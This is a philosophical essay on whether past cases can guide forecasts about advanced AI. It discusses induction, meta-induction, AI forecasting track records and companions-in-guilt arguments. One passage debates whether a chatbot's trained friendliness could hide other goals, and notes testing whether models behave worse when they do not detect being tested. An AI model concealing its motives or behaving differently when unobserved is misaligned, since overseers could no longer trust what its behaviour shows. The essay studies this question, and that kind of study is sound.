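| 1. A computer can copy a trained model exactly | Engineering fact | Extremely well, since computers copy files all the time |
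| 2. A copy can do the same work as the original | Engineering fact | Very well, on similar chips and tasks |
| 3. Copies can share what they learn | Generalization from past systems | Well during training, less well across many different jobs |
| 4. Copies can do much of the work people do for pay | Generalization from past systems | Well for many tasks on a computer, less well for whole occupations |
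| 5. Companies can add chips and power faster than the human workforce grows | Economic regularity | Well so far, but not at many times the present scale |
| 6. Extra copies keep finding work worth more than they cost to run | Economic regularity | Well for modest increases in other inputs, not for labor on this scale |
| 7. If the number of copies grows faster than the human workforce, and work per copy does not fall enough to cancel this out, AI labor grows faster | Logic | Needs no test |

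Only link 7 is independent of experience. Suppose the number of copies doubles in a year and the useful work each does falls by 10 percent. Total AI labor then grows by 80 percent, because 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the useful work each does falls by half instead, total AI labor doesn't grow. This arithmetic would hold even in a world where nothing resembled the past, but it doesn't show which case will occur.

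Links 1 and 2 include a prediction that the next computer will copy files as faithfully as earlier ones did. We can trust this prediction because people have checked it so often and because physics and engineering explain why copying works. Much of the argument's strength comes from these two links, because a new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training, while a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate and then has to learn most of the job from the beginning.

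Link 3 is less secure. During training, developers routinely run many copies of a model on different examples and combine the resulting adjustments. Combining what a million copies have learned in a million different jobs is harder, because training a neural network on new material can make it worse at things it could already do. People know about this problem from experience with earlier networks, which is also the evidence for expecting developers to find ways around it.

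The economic links rely on the kind of history that critics of precedents often want to avoid. Companies usually buy more of something while it earns more than it costs, but each extra unit tends to earn less than the last. For example, an extra copy of an AI tax adviser may be very useful at first, but the ten-millionth may have no clients. *What will be left for us to work on?* relies on another economic regularity, the gradual adoption of new technologies. A critic who accepts that companies will buy profitable AI labor, but denies that they will be slow to adopt it, has to explain why only the first regularity will apply to AI.

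Anyone who accepts this argument relies on how files, neural networks, chip factories and companies have behaved in the past, but does not have to think that AI as a whole resembles electricity.

### Calculating what nobody has seen

Reasoning from mechanisms can still predict events that have no precedent. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting away from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where that planet must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of looking, making it the first planet discovered by calculation.

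Le Verrier also used a pattern with no known mechanism behind it. The distances of the known planets from the sun roughly followed a numerical rule, and he used that rule for his first guess at Neptune's distance. His final estimate put Neptune about 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, but the true figure is about 30. The direction he calculated was still right, because it depended mainly on Neptune's pull on Uranus.

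Both the theory of gravity and the rule about distances rested on past observations. The theory had passed many more kinds of test, but it had limits too. Mercury also strayed slightly from its calculated orbit, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but no such planet existed. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, which differs noticeably from Newton's where gravity is strong.

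Physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used known mechanisms to rule out a catastrophe. Some had worried before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 that a bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. They had no past cases of ignited atmospheres to consult. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as radiation, because the reaction would die out if the losses were always greater.

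Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. Even so, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. They still thought further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental foundations. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds their case convincing and based on well-established physics, but notes that they left open a remote possibility that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way.

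Eight years later, American weapons scientists underestimated the size of an explosion. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954, to yield at most 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, according to Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013). Fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away. It exposed 665 Marshall Islanders to too much radiation, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and one member of a Japanese fishing crew died.

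About 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert, but the fusion reactions released very fast neutrons that split it into helium and tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes the designers' model as leaving out lithium-7. Wellerstein doubts that the scientists ignored it, since they already planned to test it as a fuel. He thinks they were unsure how well it would burn and didn't expect good results. In either case, they gave almost no weight in their prediction to a reaction that turned out to be very important.

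The physicists of 1946 had an easier question in one respect, because they only needed to show that losses were greater than gains. They could exaggerate every danger they knew of and check whether the conclusion still held. The designers of Castle Bravo needed to predict the bomb's yield, which required getting every important reaction about right. They were right in their less precise expectation that the new fuel would work. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to draw only qualitative conclusions when the causes are new, although being right about the fuel did not protect the people under the fallout.

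A precedent could have warned the planners about the fallout, but they misread it. The United States had exploded another hydrogen bomb on a Pacific reef in 1952, and Wellerstein writes that it caused much the same contamination. But the wind carried the fallout over open sea, and people seem to have measured radiation only on the islands. Many of the planners therefore believed there had been very little fallout.

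### How doubts add up

A long argument can be weak even if every step is strong. Suppose an argument has eight steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Someone who finds each step convincing can easily feel much surer of the conclusion than that.

Well-tested links barely lower the probability that a whole argument holds. In the argument about AI labor, link 7 is certain and the first two are nearly so. If the other four each have a probability of 0.9, all seven hold with a probability of about 0.66. A critic would therefore weaken the argument more by questioning the links about sharing, capability, supply and demand than by pointing out how many links it has.

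The conclusion may also be true even if the argument for it fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the eight-link argument guarantees its conclusion when sound, and the conclusion otherwise has an even chance of being true, the conclusion's probability is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.72. The estimate of an even chance often comes from other arguments or from the record of similar cases, so a forecaster who rejects all precedents has fewer ways to make it.

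The formula matters most when an argument implies that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly recalled that calculations had put the risk of a global catastrophe at slightly under three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

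Ord and colleagues separate mistakes in a theory, in a model based on it, and in the calculations. Le Verrier wrongly predicted a planet because the theory he used fails close to the sun, while the mistake at Castle Bravo came from a poor model of the bomb. As an example of a calculation mistake, they cite a Mars spacecraft lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Calculation mistakes are the easiest to catch because a second team can repeat the calculations, but a second team that shares the first team's beliefs about lithium-7 will repeat the Castle Bravo mistake.

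### Tested parts in an untested range

The bomb tested at Bikini produced enough fast neutrons to split a significant amount of lithium-7, and its designers had misjudged what would follow. The reaction was consistent with the laws of physics, but knowing how a part behaves under some conditions, or in combination with some other parts, may not be enough to predict what it does elsewhere. The argument about AI labor could fail in the same way. Each copy of a model might do good work on its own, but a million copies that share what they learn could also share a mistaken lesson and all act on it at about the same time.

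To rule this out, a forecaster needs to know that the mechanism works the same way in the new setting. Daniel Steel, the philosopher who questioned Norton's theory of induction, calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Suppose toxicologists want to use rats to learn whether a chemical causes cancer in people. They need reason to think the chemical acts in people as it does in rats. But if they already knew in detail how it acts in people, they wouldn't need the rats.

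Steel thinks researchers can avoid this problem by learning only part of what happens in people. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists can trace how it causes cancer in rats, identify the steps where species are most likely to differ, and compare people with both animals at those steps. People turn out to be more like rats than mice, so rats are the better guide. But the toxicologists still need to know where species tend to differ, and they learned that from earlier studies.

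Reasoning from mechanisms is harder for AI systems far more capable than any that exist, because nobody can examine even part of how they work. It is more promising for the next generation of models, provided developers know what causes a failure in current ones.

Engineers can list every arithmetical operation that a neural network performs, but they mostly can't explain how these operations produce a plan or a mistaken belief. So some forecasts from mechanisms are much better founded than others. People can predict that a model will be easy to copy without knowing how it reasons. To predict what a far more capable model will try to achieve, they must either understand its inner workings or assume that it will behave like systems they have already observed.

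### Similar parts in a new structure

In an example from Yudkowsky, someone might predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died. A chemist who had never heard of a hemlock poisoning could make the same prediction from how the poison affects the junctions between nerves and muscles. The chemist would still be relying on past observations, but of other molecules. Yudkowsky has the chemist explain, "I've seen lots of organic molecules and I know how they behave".

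He applies the same idea to the origin of life. No earlier event resembled it as a whole, but the atoms in the first self-copying molecule behaved as atoms always had. He writes that causal reasoning can therefore deal with a new thing if that thing consists of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure". He doubts that he would have foreseen birds from that first molecule, and wonders whether he would have expected it to spread no further than its tidal pool.

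"Sufficiently similar" is a resemblance assumption. A person who reasons from mechanisms assumes that the parts of the new case will behave like parts already observed, not that the whole case will turn out like an earlier one. This avoids analogy in the thick sense, a transfer from one domain to another, but not in the thin sense, which covers any reliance on similarity. So the first step of the collapse argument still holds. Yudkowsky can refuse to compare AI with farming and still make predictions, but someone who thinks AI resembles nothing observed, even in its parts, has no mechanisms to reason from.

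Reasoning from parts instead of wholes is often worthwhile because parts recur far more often. There have been perhaps four great jumps in growth, but engineers have watched chips and files behave in countless situations and can test them again. They can't so easily test the new structure that the parts would form. If a critic rejects the Industrial Revolution as a guide only because AI is new, an opponent can point out that the structure in the critic's own argument is just as new. Yudkowsky's point about Moore's law avoids this weakness because he names the cause that would change, the speed at which chip designers think, so people can still trust records that don't depend on it.

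## Reichenbach's practical case for induction and the record of AI forecasts

Reasoning from mechanisms also relies on past observations, and because of Hume's dilemma, it seems nobody can show that past observations are a reliable guide. Hans Reichenbach accepted this, but argued in 1938 that induction is still worth using because it will succeed if any method can, an argument philosophers call his pragmatic vindication of induction. Henderson repeats Reichenbach's comparison with a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. On this view, someone who refuses to learn about AI from any past case is like a patient who refuses the operation.

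### The straight rule and its posits

Reichenbach defended the straight rule, which is to expect the frequency observed so far to continue. If 18 of the first 20 companies in a new industry lose money, someone following the rule expects 90 percent of such companies to lose money. If only 12 of the next 20 do, the total is 30 out of 40, and the estimate drops to 75 percent.

His argument for the rule has four steps.

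1. The aim of induction is to find limiting frequencies. A limiting frequency is the value that an observed frequency settles down to as observations continue without end.
2. Any endless series of events either has a limiting frequency or does not.
3. If it has one, the straight rule will eventually find it, to any accuracy we like.
4. If it has none, no method can find one.

The third step follows from the definition of a limit. Let *fₙ* be the observed frequency after *n* cases. If *fₙ* has the limit *f*, then for any margin, *fₙ* eventually stays within that margin of *f*. The straight rule's estimate is *fₙ*, so it eventually stays within the margin too.

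Reichenbach concluded that people have nothing to lose by using the rule. He imagined a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody can tell him whether there are fish there, but he should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing.

Reichenbach called the rule's estimate a posit, a statement we treat as true when we act, as a gambler does when placing a bet. He did not claim that the estimate is probably right at any given moment. A posit about a limiting frequency is a blind posit, because we don't know how likely it is to be correct.

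We can use a posited frequency to rate posits about single cases. Suppose an insurer posits that 5 percent of young drivers in a city will have an accident this year. For any given driver, it should then posit that there will be no accident, and give that posit a weight of 0.95. Reichenbach thought that the weight comes from the class and that a single event has no probability of its own. The insurer still has a reason to act on such posits, because if the frequency is right, they will be correct for about 950 of every 1,000 drivers.

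Since each driver belongs to many classes, Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice is hard to follow for AI far more capable than people, because the narrowest class that contains it has no other members and we can learn very little from the broader ones.

### Too many rules and no deadline

Many other rules find limiting frequencies as surely as the straight rule does. They can add any correction to the observed frequency that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, as Carnap's rules do. After four successes in four trials, the straight rule gives a frequency of 1, while Carnap's rule with *k* = 1,000 gives 0.501. After ten million successes in a row, the two differ by less than 0.0001. A stranger rule is to expect catastrophe from every new technology until a million technologies have arrived, then follow the straight rule. This rule also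 converges, so Reichenbach's argument supports it equally.

According to Henderson, Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler to handle and carries the smallest risk. Simplicity may be a good enough reason to choose between rules that nearly agree. But after four cases the straight rule and its rivals disagree completely about what to expect, and a forecaster with only four cases needs a reason to think one estimate is better than another.

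The second standard objection is that convergence guarantees nothing about the short run, in which people make their predictions. The first thousand outcomes of an endless series are compatible with any limiting frequency, because the later outcomes can outweigh them. An insurer can at least collect many thousands of cases, but Robin Hanson had perhaps four jumps in economic growth to work from, and forecasters can't wait for a large sample of them.

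A new technology may also produce one decisive event, such as people losing control of it for good. The frequency of a single event is either 0 or 1, and there are no later cases to average out an early mistake. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce saw this difficulty in 1878. He imagined a man who must draw one card from either a pack of 25 red cards and one black or a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal misery. He should obviously draw from the first pack, even though he will never draw again.

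Peirce's solution was that a reasonable person cares about an unlimited community, whose members will together make many draws. This doesn't help with an event that could end the community. The man also has an advantage that AI forecasters lack, since he knows what is in the packs.

Lange objects, as Henderson notes, that the fisherman risks nothing by casting his net. If casting it might sink the boat, it is less obvious that he should try. A government that posits that people will control AI because they controlled earlier technologies could skip precautions it turns out to need. But declining to make any forecast also carries risk, because the government must still allow, restrict or ban the technology, and each choice suits some outcomes better than others.

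Some philosophers have tried to strengthen the long-run argument for induction. In formal learning theory, a method must reach the truth eventually and also change its answer as few times as possible on the way. Suppose the question is whether any AI system of a certain design will ever solve some problem. One person answers "none will" until a system succeeds, and so changes their mind at most once. Another answers "one will" until a hundred have failed, then switches to "none will", and may have to switch back, changing their mind twice in all. Both end up with the right answer, and the first person's method is better by this standard, but it can still be wrong for decades.

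Nielsen and Wofsey (2022) show that requiring the fastest possible convergence also restricts short-run predictions. A forecaster's estimates must be dynamically coherent, which roughly means that they fit together as evidence arrives. This excludes some erratic rules, but coherence alone still permits many others. Carnap's forecasters, for example, are coherent whatever value of *k* they choose.

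Wesley Salmon pressed both standard objections in the 1960s, but he also thought Reichenbach's argument had a sound core. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon (1991) acknowledges that the argument has not persuaded most philosophers, but maintains that the programme can succeed with some additions, including a crucial one from Reichenbach's own writings. More recently, Jochen Briesen argued in an article listed by PhilPapers that Reichenbach hinted at an answer to the most serious objection, and that there are two workable ways to complete that answer.

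### Learning from whoever has been right

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers a different objection the most destructive. A method can succeed even if a series has no limiting frequency, which Reichenbach assumed was impossible. For example, a series might have one success, then two failures, four successes, eight failures, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The frequency of successes keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds, so it has no limit. Anyone who has spotted the pattern can still predict every event, and so could a clairvoyant.

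Reichenbach answered that we would discover the clairvoyant by induction. If someone's predictions have nearly always been right, a person who follows the straight rule will expect them to be right again. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, points out that Reichenbach gave no argument that anyone could carry out this strategy. The straight rule can also give conflicting results. If half of the events so far have been successes, applying the rule to the events gives the next one an even chance of success. But if the clairvoyant confidently predicts failure, applying the same rule to the clairvoyant's record means accepting that prediction.

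The philosopher Gerhard Schurz removes the conflict by separating the two levels. Meta-induction means choosing or weighting prediction methods of any kind by their past success. In Schurz's framework, several methods each predict the next event, and the forecaster combines their predictions. Once the outcome is known, each method's prediction and the forecaster's own receive a loss between 0 and 1.

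The mathematics comes from machine learning. In one standard version, a forecaster has *m* methods and will make *n* predictions. The forecaster gives each method a weight proportional to

*e*^(−*ηL*), with *η* = √(8 ln *m* / *n*),

where *L* is the method's total loss so far, and predicts the weighted average. With four methods and 20 rounds, *η* is about 0.74. If one method has lost 2 points in total and another has lost 5, the first gets about nine times the weight of the second. The forecaster's average loss per round then exceeds that of the best single method by at most

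√(ln *m* / (2*n*)).

For four methods, this is 0.19 after 20 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000. The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, even one an opponent designed to mislead the forecaster. It therefore covers the short run, which Reichenbach's argument did not. With some ways of scoring predictions, the excess shrinks faster and the total excess never passes a fixed amount.

However, meta-induction guarantees almost nothing for a one-time outcome. After a single round, the bound for four methods is 0.83, which is nearly the largest loss possible. None of the methods has a record yet, so the forecaster weights them equally. If three confidently predict that an event won't happen and the fourth correctly predicts that it will, the average gives the event only a 25 percent chance. Getting the bound down to 0.05 takes 278 rounds.

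Forecasters also have to be able to hedge. Suppose one method always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and the forecaster must give one of these answers. The forecaster could be wrong every time, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. Giving probabilities avoids this problem, because the loss from an averaged probability is never greater than the average of the separate losses.

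Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, describes how meta-induction is supposed to solve Hume's problem in two steps. The first is the mathematical guarantee, which doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. The second is the record so far, in which inductive methods have done better than their rivals, so meta-induction favours ordinary induction. Sterkenburg thinks the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction, but that it requires a very strong claim about how successful the scientific method has been. He also thinks it supports following that method only for now, since a rival could overtake it. In a conference paper, Sterkenburg (2018) adds that new methods keep joining the pool, so Schurz's argument needs a guarantee that holds for a growing pool.

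According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well if we weight all possible worlds equally, which seems to rule out any such advantage. Wolpert illustrates this with a forecaster who always picks the method with the worst record on test data. Under equal weighting, this forecaster does as well as one who always picks the method with the best record.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that equal weighting gives a probability of zero to all the endless sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are infinitely many such sequences, and intelligent methods can do better than guessing only in them. If the perverse forecaster's predictions are available, the meta-inductivist can also add them to the pool and will follow them if they turn out best. Schurz finds meta-induction harder to defend in the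 short run, where he concedes it does slightly worse than the best method. He thinks this is acceptable because meta-induction does well in orderly conditions and avoids heavy losses in disorderly ones.

This answers Wolpert only in part, because the guarantee is relative to the methods in the pool. A forecaster who combines four astrologers will do nearly as well as the best of the four. A forecaster can predict AI well this way only if at least one method in the pool does.

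### How AI forecasters have done

People have now made enough forecasts about AI to compare the methods behind them. A tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on mostly geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve. The first three rows cover tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

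| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose a meta-inductivist had treated these as four rounds and counted each group's loss as one minus the probability in the table. The superforecasters' losses would add up to 3.61 and the experts' to 3.02, so the formula above would give the experts about twice the weight of the superforecasters. But weighting by past success can't correct an error that the whole pool shares. Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than an even chance, so any weighted average of their forecasts would have done so too.

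The experts' advantage on AI may not show that they are better forecasters. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected \$4.50 and the median expert \$3.50. So experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both subjects, and were closer to the truth on AI, where progress was fast.

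Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited the simple rules.

Forecasts since then show a similar pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, yet in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached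 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of \$90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already \$100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then.

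Todd attributes part of the error to uncertainty about which trend to follow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the slower trend and the faster one. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as much smaller than a rise from 10 to 20 percent, although both are doublings and therefore equal steps when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

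One group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly newsletter readers and social media followers. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were also nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research problems. But they predicted 62 percent on a cybersecurity test where AI reached 82, and they expected three AI companies to have \$16 billion in combined annualised revenue, when the actual figure was almost twice that.

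These records support modest advice about short-run forecasts of AI's abilities. For test scores a year or two ahead, extending the recent trend has been a good starting point, AI specialists have been better guides than superforecasters, and forecasts have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. The evidence is thinner than the number of questions suggests, because the same general progress raised scores on many tests at once. A group that underestimated that progress would get all of them wrong for the same reason. Todd's remark that people would have done well to expect company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months also relies on hindsight, because only the results showed which adjustment worked.

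### From test scores to one-time outcomes

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is a much weaker guide to whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Similarly, in the survey that Epoch AI describes, participants who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected it later. So we cannot settle a long-run disagreement by comparing how well each side predicted last year's benchmark scores.

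The questions change as well as the time scale. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo 2026) argues that AI's course will increasingly depend on politics, economics and culture, which forecasters have predicted less well than technical progress. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the following five years. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but the great surge of AI propaganda and the ideologically divided internet in his scenario did not happen as he expected. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo later wrote with a team, has been roughly right about technical progress so far but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

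For rare catastrophes, even a long record does little to show which forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a global AI disaster at 0.1 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. Over 20 years, the total risk would be about 2 percent on the first forecast and 18 percent on the second, a difference that would matter greatly to any government. Yet if the 20 years pass without a disaster, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1. A rule of always predicting "no disaster" would also have a perfect record until a disaster happened.

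The forecasters are changing too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. Over nine months, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and among experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters in 2026 have partly learned from their earlier errors, so their next forecasts may be less wrong than those errors suggest.

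Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He adds that researchers still need to find out how far this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won an election. Many of the most important questions about AI are conditional in this way. A forecaster can predict what would happen if governments paused AI development, but nobody can score the prediction unless governments do pause it.

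Trusting any of these records is itself an induction. Schurz's guarantee is mathematical, but it concerns the average over a whole series of forecasts and does not imply that the method with the best record will do well on the next question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, and that record fitted "good at forecasting" and "good at forecasting geopolitics" equally well. Anyone who relied on the broader description in 2022 would have preferred the group that proved less accurate on AI.

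People who cite forecasters' mistakes as an argument against forecasting AI also rely on induction. If they argue that nobody can know what AI will do next because it has surprised nearly everyone so far, they are drawing a conclusion about future forecasts from past ones. A person who holds that no past case is evidence about AI can't consistently do this. Someone who rejects only some precedents can, but most of the errors about AI's abilities were underestimates, which are a better reason to expect progress to outpace forecasts than to expect nothing in particular.

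## Whether doubt about AI precedents spreads to all induction

Citing forecasters' past mistakes while rejecting every other precedent is a limited inconsistency. The fourth step of the collapse argument is the broader charge that the reason for rejecting AI precedents is a reason to reject every prediction, so anyone who accepts it must also stop expecting bread to nourish them. This is a companions-in-guilt argument. It answers a doubt about one kind of belief by showing that the doubt applies equally to another kind that the doubter wants to keep.

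### How companions-in-guilt arguments work

Philosophers have mostly used these arguments to defend morality. For example, a skeptic says that moral claims can't be objectively true because nobody can justify the most basic ones without assuming others like them. A defender replies that nobody can justify the basic rules of logic without using logic. If the skeptic still trusts logic, circularity can't be the problem with morality. *Companions in Guilt Arguments* (Cowie 2018) describes this as a complaint that the skeptic's argument overreaches.

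Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone rejects all precedents about AI because AI is new.
2. Tomorrow's loaf of bread is new too.
3. If newness defeats the inference to AI, it also defeats the inference to the loaf.
4. The inference to the loaf is good.
5. So newness does not defeat the inference to AI.

The argument depends mostly on its third line, whose counterpart in ethics *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) calls the Parity Premise. The conclusion is modest, since a precedent that survives one bad objection may still be worthless. The encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy* also warns that these arguments can be used in either direction. A person who is surer of line 3 than of line 4 can give up the prediction about the loaf and conclude that they can predict nothing at all.

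The entry distinguishes two versions. In one, argument by entailment, the trusted claims imply the disputed ones. Hilary Putnam argued, for instance, that ordinary notions such as truth, fact and reason commit us to objective values. If predictions about bread rested on a principle that also covered AI, nobody could consistently accept them and reject predictions about AI. Sober's objection to Hume removes that general link. Some narrower links remain, such as the assumption about silicon behind predictions about both phones and AI data centers, but that assumption implies nothing about whether people will keep control of AI.

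In an argument by analogy, the two kinds of claim only share the suspicious feature. The fourth step of the collapse argument is an argument by analogy, because the feature bread and AI share is newness. Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, shows how easily such arguments fail. Suppose someone reports a silvery bird with gills that weighs 500 grams, and calls it a "gird". Pointing out that some vegetables also weigh 500 grams would not defend girds, since their weight was never the reason for doubting them. Pointing out that fish have gills doesn't help much either, because fish live in water, and gills are a serious problem for an animal that spends its whole life in the air.

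Newness is like gills in this respect. Tomorrow's loaf is new only in its date, whereas a system more capable than its makers is new in a way that could well affect whether they control it. Someone who objects to that combination of newness and greater capability isn't objecting to newness alone, so line 3 doesn't apply to them.

The philosopher Renford Bambrough listed many features that moral claims share with logic and science, and accused the moral skeptic of being "partial and selective" with an argument of "indefinitely wide scope". Lillehammer observes that each shared feature removes one ground for doubt, so a long enough list can gradually leave the skeptic with none. A defender of AI precedents could argue the same way. Each election is new, economies are complicated, and nobody can prove what a new drug will do, yet we learn from the past in all three cases. So novelty, complexity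 or lack of proof alone is not enough to rule out learning from precedents. But logic might have a further feature that morality lacks, such as being indispensable to thought, and bread might likewise have one that AI lacks.

### A coworker's cookies

People have already used this kind of argument about AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, we dismiss the second possibility, and they think we should do the same with AI.

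The reply works against the bare observation that many motives fit the same behaviour, but less well against the reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave. Nobody selected the coworker from billions of variants for seeming generous, and we know a lot about why people usually bake for their colleagues. Parents do train children to be polite, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large. Researchers can also investigate it, for example by checking whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

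Barnett and colleagues themselves reject precedents when they see a relevant difference. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans without giving them evolution's "goal" of leaving descendants. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They prefer to compare training to how a brain learns. They also expect developers to make AI safer by trial and correction, as engineers did with cars and planes. Replying that every analogy has differences would not answer their objection about the genome.

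### Van Fraassen and the things nobody can see

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether someone can doubt some claims without having to doubt others. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are true. Someone who accepts a theory about electrons need only believe what it implies about observable things.

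"Observable" here means observable without instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that the moons of Jupiter count, because we would see them if we were close enough, but a paramecium under a microscope does not. The microscope shows us an image, and van Fraassen thinks we can treat that image as we treat a rainbow, which everyone can photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky. So he withholds belief about things too small to see, but accepts claims about visible things that nobody has looked at.

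Critics found this arbitrary. Paul Churchland called a distinction "only very feebly principled" if it rests on the accident that people can change their location but not their size. Ian Hacking described a machine that makes grids of one shape in smaller and smaller sizes. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but several unrelated types of microscope show them with the shape the machine was set to produce. Hacking thought it unreasonable to believe in the large grids and stay undecided about the small ones. Van Fraassen answered that Hacking had assumed the point in dispute, that the machine had succeeded in making the small grids. He added that agreement among microscopes need not have a true explanation.

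Gideon Rosen's objection is closer to the collapse argument. Today's evidence fits both the claim that a theory fits everything observed so far and the claim that it fits everything observable, past and future. If believing in electrons is wrong because it goes beyond the evidence, then believing the theory's predictions for next week is wrong too. Van Fraassen had already written in 1980 that, by parity of reasoning, his arguments might show that evidence "never warrants a conclusion that goes beyond it", and he called that result unacceptable.

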